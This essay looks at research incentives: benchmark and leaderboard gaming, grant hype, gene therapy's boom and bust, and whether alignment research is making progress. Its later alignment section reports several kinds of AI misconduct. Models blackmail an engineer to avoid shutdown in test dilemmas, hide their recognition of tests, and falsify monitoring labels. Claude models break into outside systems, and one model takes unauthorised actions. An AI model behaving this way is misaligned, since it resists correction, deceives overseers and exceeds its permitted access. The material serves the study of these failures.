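A benchmark even helped researchers escape an earlier lock-in. Many of them distrusted neural networks until 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, ImageNet gave the field more power to tell a better paradigm from a worse one, because researchers could win with an unpopular method without first persuading anyone of its merits.

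Benchmark rankings have also been more reliable than critics might expect. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era models on a very different dataset of noisy web images. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed the same. However, *Position* (2026) cites evidence that rankings often depend on the choice of test set and that random variation can hide small gains. Both could be right if benchmarks identify large improvements well and small ones badly.

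Hardt thinks language models have made benchmarks less reliable. These models train on huge amounts of internet text, so a model may do well because its training data included similar questions. Many benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

### How can companies distort a leaderboard?

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for chatbots, users ask anything they like, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard's operators had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

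Testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result can raise a company's score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but luck typically moves a score up or down by about 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tests only one version gets no such advantage.

Companies with more models on the site also received more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models that anyone can download shared about 30%. When the team trained a model on leaderboard data, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test didn't improve. Several team members worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of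 the analysis and defended private testing as a way for developers to find the version that people prefer.

### When does a shared measure help?

A shared measure is most useful when researchers can't raise their score without getting closer to solving the central problem. Biologists wanted to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested methods for doing so. Its organisers use proteins whose shapes haven't been published yet, so entrants can't look up the answers, and anyone who wins by a large margin must have made progress on the problem itself. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could.

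A measure does more harm if researchers can improve their scores without making progress on the problem it is meant to track. A program might recognise cows by the grass behind them and fail on a photo of a cow on a beach, and an AI system might pass a safety benchmark without being safe. New test examples can reveal such shortcuts, but researchers may get less credit for collecting them than for a high score on the old test.

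In some fields, nobody knows what to measure. If origin-of-life researchers ranked experiments by how much RNA they produced, chemists could raise the yield by using purified ingredients that the early Earth may never have had. The ranking would produce a clear winner every year, and students would learn the winning method, but the field might be moving away from explaining how life began.

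## Does promising breakthroughs win research money?

If nobody can measure progress on a central problem, funders have to rely partly on what researchers say they will achieve. *Promissory rhetoric* means claims about future results made to win support. Every grant application contains some, because it asks for money to do something that nobody has done yet. Companies also make such claims to investors and the public, as AI companies have about alignment.

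### How does a promise become an obligation?

Sociologists who study these claims call their subject the *sociology of expectations*. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe it as studying how people use claims about a technology's future to raise money and coordinate their work, rather than predicting whether the technology will work. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) later introduced the approach in an editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

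Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, added an account of what happens when they fail. Together, their ideas give a cycle:

1. **Promise.** Researchers say that their approach could solve an important problem. Others are making promises too, so Brown thinks a promise almost has to be exaggerated to attract enough interest.
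2. **Support.** Funders, companies and patients' groups commit money or lend their backing.
3. **Obligation.** Supporters now expect results, so researchers turn the broad promise into specific commitments, such as starting a clinical trial by a certain date.
4. **Milestones.** Supporters judge the field by these commitments. A trial is much easier to check than progress towards a cure, so researchers may start trials before they know enough to learn much from them.
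5. **Disappointment.** Problems pile up. Advocates often respond by promising even more, because their supporters have begun to doubt them. Eventually they can't keep this up, and support collapses suddenly.
6. **Relabelling.** Researchers and funders move to a newer field that hasn't yet disappointed anyone, or continue similar work under another name, and the promises start again.

Brown saw much of this in British research on transplanting animal organs into people. A member of the body that regulated the research recalled that the technique had seemed "just around the corner". The drug company Novartis then withdrew its funding from the main British firm almost overnight, as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. But a collapse doesn't prove the idea wrong, and surgeons have since transplanted hearts and kidneys from gene-edited pigs into patients.

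Funders can end up backing overoptimistic promises through selection alone, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose five teams estimate how long they will take to develop a treatment. All of them would actually need 20 years, and their estimates are typically off by about 5 years in either direction. If the funder always backs the most optimistic team, the winning estimate will average about 14 years.

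### Do researchers promote their work more than they used to?

In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (2022), Millar, Batalo and Budgell studied 901,717 abstracts of NIH-funded projects from 1985 to 2020. They found 1,888 adjectives that had become more or less common between the first and last years. Two of the researchers then read examples of these adjectives in use. They counted a use as promotional if the writer could have dropped the adjective or chosen a more neutral word without changing the information, and classed an adjective as hype if more than 30% of its uses were promotional.

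This left 139 adjectives, of which 130 had become more common and 9 less common. In 1985, 72% of abstracts contained at least one of them, and by 2020 97% did. Adjectives as a whole were no more common than before, so promotional ones had partly replaced others. The largest changes were:

| Adjective | Change in uses per million words, 1985–2020 |
|---|---|
| novel | +1,054 |
| critical | +555 |
| key | +461 |
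| innovative | +391 |
| scientific | +334 |
| detailed | −121 |
| important | −147 |
| major | −261 |

Combined use of the 139 adjectives rose from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words, or from about two to five in a 400-word abstract.

The count is only a rough measure of hype. An adjective could qualify even if most of its uses were neutral, and the list includes ordinary words such as "first" and "international". *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) provides formal guidelines that help people label individual uses more reliably. Words also lose force as people overuse them. "Novel" appeared in 36% of abstracts in 2020, and Millar and colleagues think it may be coming to mean little more than "new".

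Competition for money could explain some of the increase, but so could NIH's instructions. When Millar and colleagues did their study, NIH told reviewers to score "significance" and "innovation", so applicants had good reason to use similar words. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) note in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, a study of NIH's funding announcements, that some commentators thought the agency was partly responsible.

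Promotional language in grant applications may carry over into published papers. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found that 133 of the same 139 adjectives also became more common in 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded research. Trends for particular words matched those in the grant abstracts. They think this is partly due to how researchers write applications, though a general change in scientific English could affect both kinds of abstract.

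The first study couldn't show whether hype wins grants, because NIH publishes only the abstracts of successful applications. If rejected applicants used just as many of these words, the words gave nobody an advantage.

### Do applications with more promotional words win more often?

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) obtained both rejected and successful grant applications for *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*. They had the full text of 13,520 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, from 2015 to 2022. The foundation funded 16.8% of them. They also had 3,210 proposals to NIH and the US National Science Foundation from one American university.

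They calculated the share of each proposal's words that were among Millar's 139 adjectives. The median was about 1%. They then adjusted for factors including the proposal's length and readability, the amount of money requested, and the applicant's age, publications, citations and earlier grants.

At Novo Nordisk, each extra percentage point in the share of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For a proposal with the median share of these words, one extra point corresponds to a rise in the estimated chance of funding from 14.8% to about 20%. In a proposal of average length, that is the difference between roughly 29 promotional words and 57. The American proposals showed a similar but less certain pattern.

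This is a large difference for so few words, but the words may not have caused it. Peng and colleagues couldn't measure how good the ideas were. Applicants with strong early results may write more confidently and also deserve the grant more. Skilled grant writers may use more of these words and also explain their work better in ways the adjustments miss.

The researchers tried to find out how promotional words might work by replacing them with neutral synonyms, such as "a different innovation" for "a revolutionary innovation". Software then scored how positive each version sounded. Replacing every promotional word lowered the scores of 92% of the NIH proposals and 88% of the National Science Foundation ones.

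No reviewer read the altered proposals, so the experiment shows only that software scores promotional words as positive. Some replacements also changed the meaning or read badly, such as "a necessary need". Positive tone doesn't seem to explain the link between promotional words and funding. Positive-sounding proposals won funding more often, but once Peng and colleagues took promotional words into account, tone no longer made a clear difference. If promotional words worked by making proposals sound positive, we might expect tone to account for at least some of their effect, although the software's scores may be too crude to detect it.

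A better experiment would give reviewers the same proposal in two versions, chosen at random, and compare their scores.

### Do these words inform reviewers or mislead them?

Peng and colleagues think promotional language may help reviewers recognise new ideas. They measured novelty by whether a proposal cited unusual combinations of journals, and found that more novel proposals used more promotional words. But an extra percentage point of these words was associated with only 1.4 more points of novelty, while proposals typically differed from the median by about 6 points. A reviewer therefore couldn't learn much about a particular proposal's novelty from its promotional language.

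Novelty had no clear relationship with funding at Novo Nordisk, and reviewers in the medical school experiment gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. If promotional words helped mainly by revealing novelty, we would expect novel proposals to do better. Reviewers may instead have responded to the wording itself, or to some other strength that usually comes with it.

Grants whose proposals used more promotional language also led to papers in more prestigious journals. An increase from 1% to 2% promotional words was associated with a rise in the papers' average journal impact factor from 6.9 to 8.6, and with about one more publication. Many of the papers were too recent to have gathered citations, so Peng and colleagues used impact factors, which are a poor guide to individual papers. The promotional words may have reflected real promise, or people who promote their work well to funders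 may also promote it well to editors.

Even if the words carry some information now, any applicant can add them. If everyone learns that "groundbreaking" goes with success, weak applicants will use it as readily as strong ones and reviewers will learn nothing from it, as Goodhart's law predicts. An honest applicant who leaves it out may then look unsure of the idea. Peng and colleagues trust scientists' honesty to prevent this, but the spread of "novel" suggests that honesty may not be enough. *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026) argues that the same words may also put off patent examiners, who could take them as overstatement.

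These studies count adjectives, so they can't show whether proposals that promise to solve a field's central problem win more money. An applicant can call a routine project "critical" as easily as a bold one.

### What happened when gene therapy promised too much?

Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* reports that when the first trials began, around 1990, people expected that within a decade gene therapy would treat diseases caused by a single faulty gene.

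Money and trials for gene therapy soon followed. By June 1995, an NIH committee had approved 106 trials, and 597 people had taken part. NIH was spending about $200 million a year, and companies were probably spending more. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel to assess what the spending had achieved. The panel's *Report and Recommendations* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) found that no trial had clearly shown that the treatment worked.

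The panel's criticisms closely match the milestone stage of the cycle. It said researchers had hurried into trials and neglected basic questions, such as how to get genes into enough cells and keep them working. Many trials lacked proper comparison groups or clear measures of success, and the panel thought only a minority could yield useful basic information. It also blamed researchers and their sponsors for "overselling" results, and urged the heads of NIH's institutes not to fund gene therapy just to round out their programmes.

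Enthusiasm for gene therapy may also have drawn attention away from other treatments. The panel gave the example of statins, which researchers developed after studying how the body regulates cholesterol. It suggested that amid that enthusiasm in 1995, scientists who found a disease gene might have thought only of gene therapy and missed such a drug.

Kathryn Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* describes how companies objected to the panel's report, which had criticised them for using trials to attract investors. The panel agreed that some trials were necessary, because animals with conditions such as cystic fibrosis don't develop the same illness as people.

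By 1999, Varmus thought the field had responded with more basic research and more restraint, according to Debbie Strickland in the trade newsletter BioWorld Today. That September, a teenager named Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial. Soon afterwards, the treatment in another trial caused leukaemia in several boys. PLOS's *Gene Therapy Update* (2019) says Gelsinger's death halted the field, but the number of new trials suggests a smaller setback. Reverse Rett's *Global outlook on genetic medicines* reports that new trials increased through the 1990s and stayed at about 100 a year from 1999 to 2012. The number then rose to a peak of 246 in 2020.

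In 2003, months after leukaemia cases led to the suspension of gene therapy trials, the British government promised £10 million to revive the field and suggested that the first licences might come within five to ten years. Brown discussed this as an example of governments accepting unrealistic expectations. Europe approved its first gene therapy nine years later, in 2012, and the United States followed in 2017.

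### Does hype solve problems sooner?

Gene therapy partly supports both sides. Researchers had to redesign the viruses that carry genes into cells before the treatments succeeded, and this was the kind of work the panel said they had neglected in the rush to trials. But without the early promises, NIH and companies might never have paid for so many people to work on gene therapy.

Hype can also get people to start work when each is waiting for someone else to go first. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde found that excitement about hydrogen and fuel cells set off a race to innovate before the disappointment came.

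Whether a boom helps depends partly on how much work the field would otherwise have done. Suppose a field has 250 researchers for 5 years, after which 200 leave and 50 stay for another 15. This gives 2,000 years of work, the same as 100 researchers for 20 years. But if everyone spends their first three years learning the field, training takes 750 years in the boom and only 300 in the steady field, which leaves 1,250 productive years compared with 1,700. If the alternative was just 50 researchers for 20 years, however, the field would have had only 850 productive years, so the hype would have helped despite the extra time spent on training.

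A count of one field's researchers doesn't show whether those who leave do good work elsewhere, or whether the field's money came from other fields that made more modest promises.

Comparing fields or countries might help. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) studied gene therapy, internet telephony and high-temperature superconductors, and found that both the pattern of hype and the fields' ability to cope with disappointment varied a lot. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication* found that gene therapy's promoters in Britain, Denmark and Germany differed in how optimistic they were in the early 1990s. Researchers could check whether the more restrained countries did more basic work and kept more of their scientists after 1999. It would still be hard to tell which country's approach brought the treatments sooner, because each country could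 use the others' discoveries.

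## Has alignment research produced more papers than progress?

Alignment research fits the pattern of the earlier fields only if its output is growing while its core problems stay open. The growth is easy to establish, but the state of the core problems is harder to judge, partly because researchers disagree about which problems are core.

### How fast is the literature growing?

In July 2026, a small research project published a count of AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It covered all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

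| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The conferences also grew, but if safety papers had kept their 2019 share of conference papers, there would have been only about 40 in 2026.

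A language model sorted every paper, by title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. The boundaries between classes are fuzzy, so a paper on why chatbots generate false information, for example, could reasonably go in either of the first two.

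A constant error rate can't explain the growth. The model labelled only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety papers. Even if all 9 labels were wrong, the same error rate would produce only about 40 false safety papers in 2026. Changes in wording could explain more of the growth. Someone who studied how to fool an image classifier in 2019 might have written about "robustness", while someone doing similar work now might mention "safety" in the abstract. I doubt this accounts for most of the 111-fold increase.

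The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, rejected papers, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of alignment research appears. It includes only nine papers on *AI control*, which means getting useful work out of an AI system while assuming it may be trying to get round its safeguards. Yet Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute among those working on control. Most of the evidence below also comes from company and nonprofit websites, so a count of conference papers would miss it.

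### Which topics get the papers?

These are some of the 17 topics, with totals for 2019 to 2026:

| Topic | What researchers study | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside AI models | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | How to train models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | How models cope with inputs meant to fool them | 298 | 13% |
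| Red-teaming | How to make models misbehave, to find weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | How to block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems that know more than people do | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | Whether models hide what they are doing | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 | 1% |

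About a third of these papers concern attacks on models and defences against those attacks, so the count covers much more than alignment. Only 7% are about scalable oversight, which shares its name with one of the core problems.

Each paper gets only one topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to supervise a model may not count towards oversight. Some kinds of work also take longer to write up. One team could publish five tests of new attacks in the time another needs for a single theorem. A topic may have few papers because it is neglected, because its researchers publish elsewhere, or because nobody has found a promising approach. The counts therefore don't show that researchers neglect oversight, or that interpretability is four times as important.

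The topic labels also don't show whether a paper addresses a core problem. A paper on alignment training might study how good behaviour carries over to new situations, or it might raise a score on a popular benchmark by two points. The people who did the count considered scoring each paper's relevance to catastrophic risks, but found that language models did this poorly and human judges sometimes disagreed with each other.

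### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

The most detailed evidence of progress comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025, it reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that was about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer over an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma. A token is a word or part of a word.

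| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row matters most. In its training text, a person has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the text looks much less like the test. It still worked as well as the best alternative, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also misbehaved least in a broader assessment.

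The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Another copy of Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In separate experiments, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training also lasted through later training by reward.

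Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, a direct example of Goodhart's law. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because developers lose a way to detect misalignment without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

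These experiments are real progress on one core problem because they show that some training carries over to situations it didn't cover. They don't show that this will hold for much more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

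Anthropic has since published a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, because some training generalises well but developers can't yet count on it.

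### Could the models be recognising the tests?

A model might also get a good score because it detects that someone is testing it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed 0% misaligned on Anthropic's tests, but it had detected that they were tests.

Models don't always mention such suspicions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. Researchers used it on cases where Claude chose not to blackmail anyone and said nothing about a test. The explanations still included phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

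This makes low scores harder to trust, but it probably doesn't explain all of the improvement that Kutasov and colleagues found. They used models whose initial training took place before the blackmail test was published, so the models couldn't have been trained on descriptions of it. It is also hard to see why giving people ethical advice would teach a model to spot staged scenarios.

### Are models becoming easier to supervise?

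Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad behaviour. This helps people supervise a system even when they couldn't have solved the problem themselves. But it works only if the important reasoning appears in the text.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. So a supervision method that works on one model may work less well on its successor. Interpretability researchers hope to inspect a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning, and Lindsey says this has become more urgent.

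Developers could also use AI to supervise AI, but the supervisors may be unreliable. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

Some failures have affected real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models may have believed they were attacking practice targets, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. That excuse is weaker for a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions. In *Improving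 our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the first four. This is reassuring about how often such cases occur, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because in most of the transcripts the models probably had no chance to break into anything.

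### Why did an outside reviewer think the risk was low?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a long assessment of the risks from its models. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

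METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

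The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their reasoning still matters despite these limits. If models are safe mostly because they are weak, today's low risk is poor evidence that alignment research has solved its core problems, and the risk could rise as models improve.

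### What counts as a core problem?

Researchers can accept all of this evidence and still disagree about how much progress it represents. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) focuses on how an AI behaves when it could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test this directly, so they have to infer it from situations in which the AI can't do much damage. Similarly, a bank can check whether a new cashier takes small sums, but this doesn't establish what the cashier would do with a million pounds and no chance of getting caught.

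On this view, a better score on the blackmail test is useful only if it helps researchers predict behaviour in situations they can't test. Carlsmith's plan begins with getting an AI to follow instructions in safe situations, so work on current models is part of it. The disagreement is about how much such work can achieve.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Someone with this view can welcome every result from Kutasov and colleagues and still think the hardest part is still to come.

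Others think experiments on current models are the best way to reach the hard part. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks problems it expects to matter for advanced AI and checks its progress with experiments. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change and, according to Lindsey, now focuses more on work that could help immediately or within 18 months.

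The case for experimenting on current models is that they already recognise tests and sometimes deceive people, so researchers can study these problems directly. A theory that nobody can test may be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Experiments can also turn up surprises, such as a model behaving better in its own dilemmas after advising people about theirs.

Arb Research lists the assumptions behind *iterative alignment*, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model to improve its behaviour. It estimates that more than 500 people do this work full-time. Three of the assumptions seem especially important:

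- AI systems change fairly smoothly, so mild failures appear before catastrophic ones.
- A model would find it hard to deceive its developers successfully on its first attempt.
- Training a model to do what people want also teaches it to avoid what they don't want.

If these assumptions hold, each generation of models gives researchers a chance to fix problems before they become dangerous. If the second assumption fails, a model might behave well in every test but badly once its actions have serious consequences. Researchers could keep publishing improved scores in either case, and they couldn't tell from the scores alone which case they were in.

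Some people who think the field neglects its hardest problem also object to its theoretical work, because the abstract mathematics has little connection to the systems that companies are building. Others doubt that AI can be aligned with humanity's values, since people's values conflict. Even if they are right, it might still be possible to build an AI that reliably does what its developers and users intend.

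*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence for both sides. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten problems, including deception and excessive flattery. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models more than four times larger. But public benchmarks already existed for all ten problems. The paper contrasts these with scalable oversight, where people may not be able to tell whether a method has worked. If AI speeds up the measurable work first, the number of papers could rise even faster while progress on problems that are harder to measure remains slow.

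Even the largest topic may have started from a mistake. Early interpretability researchers found *neurons*, the small units of a neural network, that responded to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together when they run out of space, and trained additional models to separate them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that ordinary design flaws and weak tools caused this in the network that supplied much of the original evidence. After improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If Cammarata's working hypothesis is right, many papers tackled a problem that came partly from the network researchers chose to study, but AI models may also be easier to understand than most researchers feared.

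### How does alignment differ from a stalled field?

Alignment's growth is very recent, with 91% of the 2,328 safety papers in the count dating from 2024 or later. The HHMI biologists pulled ahead of their peers only after four or five years, and gene therapy took more than two decades to go from its first trials to an approved treatment in Europe. Three years of rapid growth without a solution is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. But three years is also too short to rule out a problem, because researchers could already be forming habits that will slow them down later.

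The systems that alignment researchers study also keep changing. Cells work much as they did when today's biologists were students, so old results about them usually remain useful. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues say this had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but not once models began using software tools and acting on their own. Researchers then had to solve part of the problem again for a different kind of system.

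Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure how long a task models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. If the trend continued, it would grow about a thousandfold over a three-year research grant. Methods that a researcher developed on the models available in the first year might not work on those available in the third.

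Alignment researchers can make steady progress and still fall behind, because they need working methods before companies build the systems those methods are for. Origin-of-life researchers, by contrast, can take another fifty years without their question getting any harder.

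## Which of these incentives act on alignment research in universities?

The count of safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences also included a search of each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to one of these. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text did. Papers without a tie rose from 4 to 804 and made up about 85% of the growth.

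Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019, and the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Including those could raise the 2026 share from 16% to about 17%. The split also doesn't exactly separate universities from everyone else, because a professor with a grant from a listed funder counts as tied, and some untied papers probably come from companies that weren't on the list. Still, most of the growth seems to come from people whom universities hire and promote like any other computer scientist.

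Alignment researchers disagree about how much this growth helps. Some think the core problems need focused attention, so people with other aims will rarely make progress on them. Others expect academic freedom to help with the hardest mathematical questions, because some academic may happen to have the right background. Which view is right depends partly on what academics are rewarded for.

### How do conference acceptances affect alignment research?

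Conference papers carry unusual weight in computer science compared with journal articles, as *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) points out. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) say in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an ICLR acceptance as evidence of good work, though the paper doesn't measure how much weight they give it.

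ICLR's public ratings show how much reviewers of the same paper disagree, which makes it possible to estimate how reliable its decisions are. In simulated conferences with the same amount of disagreement, a paper that would rank in the top tenth over many independent reviews had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027. Most of the decline in reliability in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale, which ICLR used as submissions surged.

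This could affect which papers a doctoral student chooses to write. In the 2027 simulation, four in ten papers right at the cut-off were accepted. Suppose a student can write either one excellent paper, in the top tenth, or two borderline ones in a year. On average, the excellent paper brings 0.75 acceptances and the borderline pair brings 0.8. With the 2023 odds, the excellent paper would have brought 0.87, making it the better choice if borderline papers had the same chance then. The difference is small, and an excellent paper may also bring citations and a reputation. A student can resubmit a rejected paper, so bad luck may only delay publication by a few months.

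The pressure to get many papers accepted is documented in computer science. It plausibly also steers researchers away from the core alignment problems, but nobody has shown this. The data behind the count are public, so someone could test it by comparing the topics of papers with and without ties to safety organisations. If ordinary academic rewards matter, the papers without ties should more often be on topics that are quick to publish.

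### Do reviewers mark down new ideas or theory?

Kargaran and colleagues used language models to sort the praise and criticism in ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers tended to praise high-rated papers for novelty and sound methods, and to fault low-rated ones for their writing, experiments and methods. We would expect the opposite if reviewers disliked new ideas. However, the novelty they praised may have been a new variation on a familiar method, and the study didn't compare equally good papers that differed in novelty. It also covered all of machine learning, not just alignment research. For now, the claim that reviewers penalize novelty in university alignment research is unsupported.

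A penalty for theory is more plausible. The founders of the Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, say that machine-learning conferences overemphasize short-term capabilities and put too little emphasis on long-term conceptual understanding. A reviewer who expects experiments may not know how to judge a paper whose main contribution is a definition or an impossibility proof. But the founders aren't neutral, because they are setting up a rival venue. Theoretical papers may also be rare at conferences because researchers don't submit them there.

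Reviewers do accept papers that don't improve benchmark scores. Interpretability papers usually aim to explain a model rather than raise its score, yet interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest safety topic at these conferences in 2023.

### Do academics have enough time and access?

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each meet once a year, so a researcher who misses one deadline can aim for another a few months later. This may encourage projects short enough to finish between deadlines. But a longer project can be submitted to any of the three, and a doctorate, which lasts several years, leaves time for one.

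The claim that the grant cycle discourages long attempts at alignment problems in universities is unsupported, because studies of grant length mostly cover biomedical researchers or academics in general. Many alignment experiments run on computers and give results within weeks, so a three-year grant may restrict alignment researchers less than it restricts researchers who breed mice. Theorists may need longer, but they also need less equipment.

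Access to strong models may be a bigger difficulty. It also makes some problems easier to work on than others, though it isn't a reward. University researchers can usually pay to send questions to a company's best public model. They generally can't retrain it or look inside it, so for that kind of work they use models that anyone can download.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the language models tested in academic papers were behind the best available models. It covered tests in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and scored each model on an index of general capability. The median paper's models were about 10 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, roughly a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

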